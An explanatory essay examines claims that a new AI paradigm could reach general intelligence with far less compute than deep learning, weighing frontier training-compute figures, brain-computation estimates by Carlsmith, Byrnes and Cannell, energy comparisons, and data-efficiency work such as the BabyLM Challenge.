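# Will a future AI paradigm need far less compute than deep learning?

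## What exactly is claimed, and by whom?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind most of today's well-known systems. It uses neural networks, which are many layers of simple units joined by connections. A training program adjusts the strengths of these connections (the network's parameters) in small steps to improve the output. A large language model, or LLM, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then tune to follow instructions, reason and act. For most of the past decade, developers made LLMs more capable largely by building bigger networks and training them on more text, which takes more computation. Some researchers consider this wasteful and expect a different kind of AI to reach general intelligence with far fewer resources. They disagree about which resource it will need less of, and only a few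 say how much less.

### Counting the calculation

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Compute totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000.

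Training compute is the computation used once to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time someone uses it.

Training starts with pretraining on huge quantities of text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI development, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when officials drafted the EU's AI Act. The later stages now use a significant amount of compute too.

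A model's compute total also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 probably used more if the experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

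### The largest training runs of 2026

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's public summary lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. At least one model has probably passed it since. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the graphics chips that do most AI training), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026) relays New York Times figures of nearly 10^27 calculations for that run and 1.8×10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018, a fifty-million-fold increase. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that 10^27 FLOP would be enough to train GPT-2, the 2019 model, a million times. Epoch AI finds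 that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Some leading models use much less. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied that the biggest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". A reasonable range for a leading model at the end of 2026 is therefore from somewhat below 10^26 to about 10^27 FLOP.

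### Improvement or new paradigm?

Deep learning itself keeps needing less training compute to reach a given level of performance. Researchers express this improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match an older method's performance. If the old method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 10^25, the gain is ten.

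A post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, gives a guess that better algorithms and data together have recently cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At 10 a year, the compute needed falls a thousandfold in three years. At 2 a year this takes ten years, and at 50 less than two. A prediction of "a thousand times less compute" is therefore hard to assess without a starting date, and a saving of that size would not be enough to show that a new paradigm had arrived.

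Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithmic progress now drives most of the growth in capability. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. These claims are all about LLMs and don't involve a change of paradigm.

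Some compute-equivalent gains hold only under certain conditions. In an example from the Epoch AI post, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate an older model, BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but only for someone who already has BERT to copy. A gain can also be scale-dependent, meaning that its size changes with the amount of compute used. The post cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the network design used in today's LLMs, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10^16 FLOP.

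A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a learning principle. The move from LSTMs to transformers was a large improvement within one paradigm, because both learn by gradient descent. In gradient descent, the training program calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error, then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. A new paradigm would learn in some other way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects one, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that its learning algorithm will be so different that today's curves relating compute to performance won't apply to it.

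### Four different savings

"Needs far less" can refer to data, energy, training compute or inference compute.

Data is the resource most of the new companies talk about. People are very sample-efficient, meaning they need little data or experience to reach a given level of skill. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours its reporter had to log before getting a Florida driving licence with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's self-driving system has covered on real roads, plus billions more in simulation.

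The energy a computation uses is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one takes, so a more efficient chip can reduce energy use without changing the algorithm or its FLOP count. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity for the equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly 1,600 watts per H100 equivalent, including cooling and other overheads.

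The compute-equivalent gain measures training compute, and a learner is compute-efficient if it needs little training compute to reach a given level of skill. Inference compute follows a separate trend. Epoch AI finds that the price of running an LLM at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Because this is a price, the decline reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as fewer operations.

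A method that needs less of one resource can need more of another. Suppose a developer finds a way to train a model on a tenth of the usual text, but the model has to go through that text fifty times instead of once. Training compute depends on the total amount of text processed, including repeats, so it rises fivefold, as does the electricity for training on the same chips. Inference compute doesn't change, because the finished network is the same size as before.

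### The claimants

Byrnes makes the boldest claim about compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that something like one consumer gaming GPU will be enough both to train human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He also puts the training compute at 1,000 times less than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. He bases the guess on his views about which computations the human brain performs, and says he will not defend it in that essay.

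Two startups have made numerical claims about data efficiency. Flapping Airplanes, which has raised $180 million, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. This estimate is not a forecast of what the company's own models will achieve. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience after their release.

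Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that LLMs will not reach human-level AI through scaling alone. His new company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. These build on his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of raw pixels or words. He hopes such a system will learn more effectively from experience than an LLM. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn by trial and error without human examples.

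Neurosymbolic researchers want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or logical search. One of them is Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, who now heads Unreasonable Labs. He told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net, and that more data and parameters make it denser but never close the last small holes, so genuinely new ideas slip through. His complaint has little to do with cost.

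| Claimant | Proposed approach | What would shrink, and by how much | Figure for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Byrnes | An undiscovered, brain-like learning algorithm | Training compute, to 1,000 times below LLMs of 2022; inference compute, to about one gaming GPU | Yes |
| Flapping Airplanes | New training objectives, possibly without gradient descent | Data; people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more efficient than current models | None reported |
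| Core Automation | Models that keep learning from experience | Data, 100 times | None reported |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | World models based on JEPA | Experience needed to learn; no factor reported | None reported |
| David Silver, Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning from scratch | Human-made data, to none | None reported |
| Yuan Cao, Unreasonable Labs (neurosymbolic) | An LLM joined to symbolic procedures | No saving reported; the aim is new ideas | None reported |

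So Byrnes is the only claimant here who gives a number for compute, and a rough check shows that the two parts of the claim are consistent. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it rose by a factor of about 600 between 2022 and 2026. A thousandth of the 2022 level is then about 1/600,000 of the compute used in the largest run of 2026, or between 10^21 and 2×10^21 FLOP. A gaming GPU that sustained 5×10^13 FLOP/s would take about a year to do that much computation. Even compared with a Claude model trained on just under 10^26 FLOP, the saving would be around 60,000-fold.

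Byrnes's factor of 1,000 is still not a compute-equivalent gain, because that requires the old and new methods to reach the same performance. He does not think LLMs will ever reach the performance he has in mind, which includes founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. If he is right, no amount of compute would let an LLM match the new system, so the ratio is undefined. If LLMs can match it, the size of the gain depends on how much compute they need, which nobody yet knows. Cao's argument is likewise about a limit on what LLMs can do, however much compute they use.

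Several of these proposals would also leave deep learning in place. A JEPA is a neural network trained by gradient descent, and Transformer counts both world models and reinforcement learning as continuations of the neural-network tradition that produced LLMs. Cao's design keeps a language model as a component. Only Byrnes, and Flapping Airplanes if it abandons gradient descent, would replace the learning principle. The others depart from LLMs rather than from deep learning, so their success would be little evidence about whether deep learning as a whole needs a great deal of compute. World models may even increase the demand for data. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose systems are roughly at the stage of GPT-2. A jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take far more data, much of it first-person video of ordinary tasks.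 Startups already pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

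## How much computing does a human brain do, and does it show what AI needs?

The human brain is the main evidence for anyone who, like Byrnes, thinks general intelligence could need little compute. A brain learns to talk, plan and do science with a finite number of cells that work at a modest speed. Estimating how many operations this takes would give an amount of compute that is enough for general intelligence, given the right software.

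### From synapses to FLOP

Byrnes starts from the estimate in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. The size of the change depends on the strength of the synapse. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron fires a spike of its own. Carlsmith's main method puts a price in FLOP on each of these events:

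FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15, and Carlsmith uses a spike rate of 0.1 to 1 per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of just 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, so the rate of around 100 that some earlier estimates assumed is too high.

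The number of FLOP needed to simulate each spike is the least certain part of the estimate. The simplest answer is one FLOP, to add the synapse's strength to the neuron's voltage. Real synapses are more complicated. For example, their effect builds up and fades over milliseconds, and one researcher assigns 40 FLOP to that alone. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per spike for such details, and for learning, widens the total to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

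These numbers depend on a judgement about which parts of the biology matter. Carlsmith counts only processes that change the signals passing between cells. Other researchers include more, and the estimates he reviews run from 10^12 operations per second to 10^43 FLOP/s. The highest is for simulating individual molecules. His other methods are weaker but don't contradict the range. One uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. On 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 10^22 bits per second, so it can't do much more ordinary, irreversible computation than that.

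Even a perfect count of the brain's computation would not give the minimum that AI needs. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. A better design already exists for chess. Byrnes estimates that a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters plays at a superhuman level, while a honey bee has around a billion synapses.

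### Lifetime compute

A person takes roughly 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and master a profession. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 10^24 FLOP, the usual figure for lifetime compute. Carlsmith's full range for the brain's FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

The leading training runs of 2026 used roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, which is 100 to 1,000 times the central estimate for a human life. A method that only matched the brain would therefore reduce compute by that factor. If the brain computes as much as the top of Carlsmith's range, the method would save nothing compared with a run of 10^26 FLOP. The brain argument supports reductions of many thousands of times only if the brain computes less than Carlsmith's central estimate or AI can learn with less compute than the brain.

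The comparison is also between very different learners. An LLM has trained on far more text than anyone could read, while a person has learned to see, walk and run a household. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and chips, made a narrower comparison in a discussion under one of Byrnes's posts, between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and the language areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He estimates that those areas do about 10^22 FLOP in a lifetime, while GPT-3 took 3×10^23 to train. He calls this fairly close. He thinks the brain works like a much larger network trained on far less text, so it gives up some compute efficiency to learn from less data.

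### Byrnes's lower figure

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, uses low values throughout Carlsmith's formula. He thinks the evidence favours 10^14 synapses and a spike rate nearer 0.1 than 1 per second, and he assumes one FLOP per spike. That gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

Byrnes suspects the true requirement is perhaps another 100 times lower, because engineers who understand what a circuit does need not imitate its parts. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles. It could also get the answer by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, but that would be orders of magnitude slower. The principle is sound, but Byrnes admits he doesn't justify the factor of 100, and he leaves it out of his main claim that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card, can do 8.3×10^13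 FLOP/s. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years refining the method.

The computer must also store what the system has learned and fetch it quickly enough. The brain seems to have far more memory than any chip. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates the brain's capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes by multiplying its number of synapses by 4.7 bits each. The largest memory among the 170 AI chips he surveyed is 288 gigabytes.

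Byrnes replies that the number of synapses is a poor guide to the amount of knowledge. He estimates that an adult has learned less than 100 billion bits of information, or about 10 gigabytes. He thinks GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it contains 100 times as much knowledge of words and facts as a person. A person's share would then be one gigabyte, stored in something like a tenth of the cortex, which implies 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. An RTX 4090 graphics card could read all of it 100 times a second.

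In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew this figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes now felt comfortable only with a limit of 100 gigabytes, or roughly a trillion bits. He says the change makes little difference to his conclusion, but it removes most of the margin in the memory argument. A store of 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and a card with the same reading speed could read all of it only ten times a second. Byrnes can still answer that any one thought draws on a small part of what a person knows, which is why people need reminding of things. His claim then depends on an algorithm that finds the right part without searching the rest.

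### One gaming GPU or a thousand?

All this concerns running a finished system. For training, Byrnes points out that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the compute that the engineer's brain uses in a year of work. Extrapolating from LLMs, the analyst Holden Karnofsky puts the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. If brain-like AI has the brain's ratio, it can be trained on any machine that can run it.

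His figures for training seem inconsistent at first. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that something like one gaming GPU will be enough and that training will take a couple of weeks. But his upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s over 10^9 seconds is 10^23 FLOP, which would take a single RTX 4090 about 38 years at 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s. Finishing in two weeks would require about 1,000 of them.

Two of Byrnes's footnotes resolve most of the conflict. In one he explains that the two weeks assume at least ten Nvidia H100s "or whatever", and that a researcher with a single gaming GPU might need many months. In the other he identifies the 2022 LLM he has in mind as GPT-4, which took 2×10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2×10^22, more than ten times the figure from projecting today's growth rate back to 2022. The higher figure is the better one to use because he names the model. It reduces the claimed saving against the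 largest run of 2026 from about 600,000-fold to about 50,000-fold.

The time a gaming card would take depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Cannell notes that the RTX 4090 can reach 10^15 FLOP/s, but only when multiplying dense matrices, which are full grids of numbers.

| Basis for the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | One RTX 4090 at 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s | One RTX 4090 at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
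| 10^14 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds | 10^23 | 38 years | 3 years |
| 10^14 FLOP/s for 20 years | 6×10^22 | 24 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2×10^22 | 8 years | 8 months |
| Ten H100s for two weeks, at 10^15 FLOP/s each | 1.2×10^22 | 5 years | 5 months |

The totals differ by at most a factor of about eight, which is good agreement for guesses of this kind. However, "many months" on one card is right only in the last column. Byrnes also assumes that the AI will learn at least 100 times faster than a child, partly through faster and more parallel hardware. That shortens the training time but doesn't change the number of operations. So his position is coherent if brain-like learning turns out to consist of the dense, low-precision arithmetic that GPUs do best.

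### Sparse circuits on dense chips

Cannell thinks a future AI paradigm won't need far less compute than deep learning. He accepts about 10^14 synaptic events per second as a fair estimate for the brain, but these events are sparse because each neuron connects to only a small share of its neighbours and most synapses are silent at any moment. A GPU is fast because it processes full grids of numbers, so most of its operations would be multiplications by zero. Cannell estimates that a GPU running a brain-sized circuit would have to update 10^15 grid entries 100 times a second, which takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

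At 10^17 FLOP per second, 10^9 seconds of computing takes 10^26 FLOP, as much as a leading training run of 2026. A straightforward copy of the brain's circuit on present chips might therefore save no training compute.

Memory adds to the problem. Cannell calculates that running a single brain-sized model would take 100 RTX 4090s, because it would need to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second, 100 times what one card can manage. In *Brain Efficiency*, he considers storage instead and estimates about 1,000 GPUs, because one GPU from 2021 has less than a thousandth of the memory required. Those 1,000 GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of the brain in parallel, since each synapse strength they fetch can serve every copy. LLMs already work this way, and Olin-Ammentorp finds that they are efficient only when a chip handles many users' requests together, because loading the parameters for one user takes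 nearly as many resources as loading them for dozens.

Byrnes disputes the premise that AI would need a circuit as big as the brain's. He argues that many synapses are duplicates. Each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn edge detection separately, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. He also estimates that one pass through GPT-3 and back takes about 3×10^11 FLOP, and that the brain's language areas use ten times as much in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. If the brain's enormous number of synapses were a way to save operations, the brain should use fewer than GPT-3. Cannell gets roughly equal numbers from the same comparison and maintains that compact storage always requires extra computation.

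Nobody has built a brain-like system on which to test this, so the estimate can't yet be narrowed beyond one to 1,000 GPUs. Where the true number falls in that range matters a great deal to whether a hobbyist could do it, but less to whether AI could need far less hardware, since even 1,000 GPUs would be at most 1% of the 100,000 or more that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra.

### What evolution contributed

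The lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP counts only the computing a brain does after birth, but a newborn's brain already has a layout, drives and rules for learning. Natural selection produced these over hundreds of millions of years. If that process was a kind of training, the estimate leaves out most of the compute that went into training the brain.

Byrnes answers that the results of evolution have to fit into the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is about 750 megabytes for the entire body. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes in their original form. Evolution can therefore only have specified how the brain's network starts out and how it learns, rather than passing on anything like a trained network. Byrnes adds that the cortex repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times, that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees,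 and that people with the same brain design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

This is a good argument against the idea that babies inherit a store of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the learning rules were easy to find, because even short rules can take a very long search. Developers have to do that search only once, through research, and each training run after that needs only the compute for lifetime learning. Evolution's contribution is therefore a better reason to expect a new paradigm to take a long time to find than to expect its training runs to need a lot of compute.

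It remains unclear how much of human ability depends on inherited structure. Byrnes cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, a full grammatical language that deaf children created without one to copy, as evidence that brains do much more than imitate. It would also fit the view that evolution gives children a head start with grammar. If so, a learner without that head start might need more training. Byrnes accepts that the brain contains some fine-tuned design, but thinks a small team could reproduce the important parts by trial and error.

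### What an existence proof proves

Byrnes calls the human cortex an existence proof for a better learning algorithm. It proves that one physical system can reach general intelligence with the amount of computing a brain does. Carlsmith cautions that this does not show whether engineers can find a program that does the same, and that the right software may be very hard to create.

Attempts to copy nervous systems have had discouraging results. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of the chip, but the methods did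 not reveal how it processed information. Byrnes agrees that nobody knows how the cortex works and that dozens of theories contradict each other. He takes this to mean that an important discovery has yet to be made.

Even after a successful discovery, the first working versions might need a lot of compute. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objects that they would be far less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of 1,000. Applied to a lifetime compute of 10^24 FLOP, that gives 10^27 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2026. Byrnes's own top doubt is similar. He thinks researchers might miss some principle that lets the brain work with little compute, and make up for it with brute force.

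### Twenty watts

A popular form of the brain argument is about electricity use. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer draws. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) observes that brains also learn over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems.

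The brain uses only 20 watts, but that figure measures the energy its hardware uses, not how much computing it does. Suppose the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and a program needs exactly as many to match it. An H100 can do about that many, using roughly 1,600 watts with overheads. The program would then use 80 times as much energy as the brain for the same number of operations. Chiel and colleagues concede that the brain's efficiency per operation may remain unknown until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP.

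Cannell attributes the brain's low energy use to how it is built. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips run at around a billion cycles a second, and a synapse stores its strength where it does its calculation. A GPU has to fetch the strengths from separate memory chips. He estimates that reading a brain's worth of them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the physical limits on energy for a computer of its size. Byrnes doubts this because nerve fibres spend a lot of energy just carrying signals. Neither view settles how many operations intelligence requires.

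Recent measurements suggest that AI doesn't always use more energy than a person. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and derived a typical value for each kind of task. At the brain's 20 watts, these values convert into brain time as follows.

| AI task | Typical energy (watt-hours) | Time in which a brain uses as much |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 minute |
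| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 14 minutes |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 7.5 hours |

A coding agent that completes a programmer's full day of work thus uses about as much energy as the programmer's brain. Energy use varies widely, from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours per reasoning answer. The comparison is similar in mathematics. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) tested models on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Among the set-ups that solved at least 80% of the problems, a correct answer used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours. Contestants get an average of 12 minutes per problem, in which a brain uses 4 watt-hours. For ordinary language, Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by the speed of normal speech and gets 6 joules per word. The LLMs he examined use less than that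 on current chips if they serve many users at once.

If a chip uses more energy than the brain on each operation but about the same on the whole task, it must be doing fewer operations. By Carlsmith's central estimate, LLMs may therefore already need less inference compute than a brain for some work. The brain also regulates the body and monitors its surroundings during the task, so the comparison somewhat overstates the compute it needs for the task itself.

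The large gap remains in training. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that the whole human body uses as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of GPT-3. Even so, high energy use would not make brain-like AI impractical. Byrnes calculates that electricity for a machine drawing 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour.

### How far below the brain could software go?

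Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group describes as a rough note, uses the computing a human brain does in a lifetime to estimate how much better AI software could become. It puts that lifetime total at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If a computation in GPT-6 is worth as much as one in a brain, matching the efficiency of human learning would cut training compute by a factor of about 100,000.

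Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because it considers the brain not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study and could learn from much better material. Their brains are undertrained for their size, have to satisfy biological constraints and evolved through a blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought counts improvements to chips separately.

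One of these assumptions is already out of date. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundredth of what Forethought expected, so the gap between the largest current training run and the brain is about three orders of magnitude. This correction lowers the total to between 7 and 13 orders of magnitude.

The estimated gains beyond the brain's efficiency are much more speculative. Taken literally, they mean that someone could train a system to human level with between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP. An RTX 4090, a gaming card, does 10^20 FLOP in two weeks and 10^14 in little more than a second, and it is hard to see how any learner could take in what an adult knows that quickly. The 10^20 end of Forethought's range is easier to believe, but it too is an estimate of possible improvement, not a known method. That improvement could come from better versions of deep learning just as well as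 from a new paradigm.

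## Does learning from less data mean using less compute?

A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train an LLM. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that a general AI would likewise learn language from millions of words rather than billions, and that efficient learning would remove the need for ever larger data centres. Whether the second claim follows from the first depends on how much calculation the learner does with each word.

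### How much less data do people need?

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024). *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) gives a consistent range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 91 million over 13 years. The Wellesley essay calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day, a deliberately unrealistic rate, would reach 105 million words by age four. It estimates that the real number is at least 10 times lower.

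LLMs read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). Thirty trillion tokens contain more than 200,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard, which is within Flapping Airplanes' range of 100,000 to 1,000,000. The startups.gallery profile *Flapping Airplanes* gives a higher figure for human input, up to a few billion tokens of text for an adult, which would make the ratio about 10,000.

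The gap in driving is about as wide. If a learner in Florida averages 30 miles an hour over the 50 supervised hours that Transformer describes, they cover 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles on real roads, roughly 130,000 times as many.

Both comparisons leave out what people learn in other ways. A teenager who starts driving lessons has already spent 16 years watching things move. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Brodsky reports that LeCun makes a similar point about language. A person would need half a million years to read an LLM's training text, but LeCun estimates that a four-year-old, awake for 16,000 hours in all, has taken in as much data through the eyes alone. By that measure, people do not learn from less data than LLMs. If the training text is 30 trillion tokens of about four bytes each, the child's eyes take in about 2 million bytes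 a second.

LeCun is counting raw signal, much of which is repetition, because the view changes little from one moment to the next. Mueller and colleagues also note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although LeCun answers that these children get their data through touch. Small language models have so far gained little from pictures. Mueller and colleagues ran a competition in which teams could train on 100 million words and as many images as they liked, and none of the eight models entered beat the organisers' own. Humans therefore learn from far fewer words than language models do, but it is uncertain whether they need less data overall.

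### What each token costs

A simple rule gives the approximate compute needed to train an LLM:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

To predict the next token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training also requires calculating how to adjust the parameters, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. Running the finished model requires only the prediction, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

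*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes the last term as the number of unique tokens multiplied by the number of epochs, or passes over those tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a network with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens in one pass, which takes 6×10^24 FLOP. A new method then reaches the same skill with a thousandth of the data, 10^10 tokens. If it also needs only one pass, training takes 6×10^21 FLOP, a thousandth as much. If it needs 1,000 passes, training takes 6×10^24 FLOP, the same as the original method. If it needs 1,000 passes and a network ten times larger, training takes 6×10^25 FLOP.

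The brain seems to use a lot of compute per word. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 4×10^23 FLOP in 13 years. That is only 15 times less than the LLM in the example, although the child has heard about 75,000 times fewer words. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because the brain uses much of its compute for things other than language, but it shows that the gap in data is a poor guide to the gap in compute.

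### Paying for data with compute

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on no more words than a child hears. Its two main tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that on the organisers' tests, winning models from the first round outscored Llama 2, a Meta model trained on far more text.

The winner of the second round, GPT-BERT, learned grammar well from such a small amount of text, but little basic knowledge about the world. It was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. It scored 86.1% on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, within 2.5 points of people. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 58.4%, and no other entry did better.

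The organisers had noticed that the first round's winners made many passes through their text, so in the second they compared scores with training compute. Entries that used more compute tended to score higher, even after Mueller and colleagues allowed for the track and the type of network. Each extra unit on their logarithmic scale of FLOP went with 2.7 more points (p < 0.01). This is a correlation among a few dozen models, but it fits how strong entries such as AntLM, which made 72 passes, worked. The most popular approach was curriculum learning, which imitates childhood more closely by giving the model its material in a planned order, such as easy sentences first, but it didn't raise scores. In the third round, the organisers added a track in which a model learns from a teacher who adapts the material (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *BabyLM Turns 3*).

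In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked how good a model they could make from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. Making the network bigger or training it for more passes over the text helped only up to a point. After that, the network began to overfit, meaning it memorised its training text and got worse at predicting new text.

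Kim and colleagues improved results by using much stronger weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. It also helped to use an ensemble, which means training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues estimate that the data saving would reach 5.17-fold with infinitely many networks of infinite size.

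Training the five networks took a lot of compute, about 1.3×10^20 FLOP assuming 16 passes over the text for each, the researchers' usual setting for ensembles. The common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of compute is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the same compute could train one network of about a billion parameters on 21 billion fresh tokens, 100 times as much text as the researchers allowed themselves. That would produce a much better model if the text were available.

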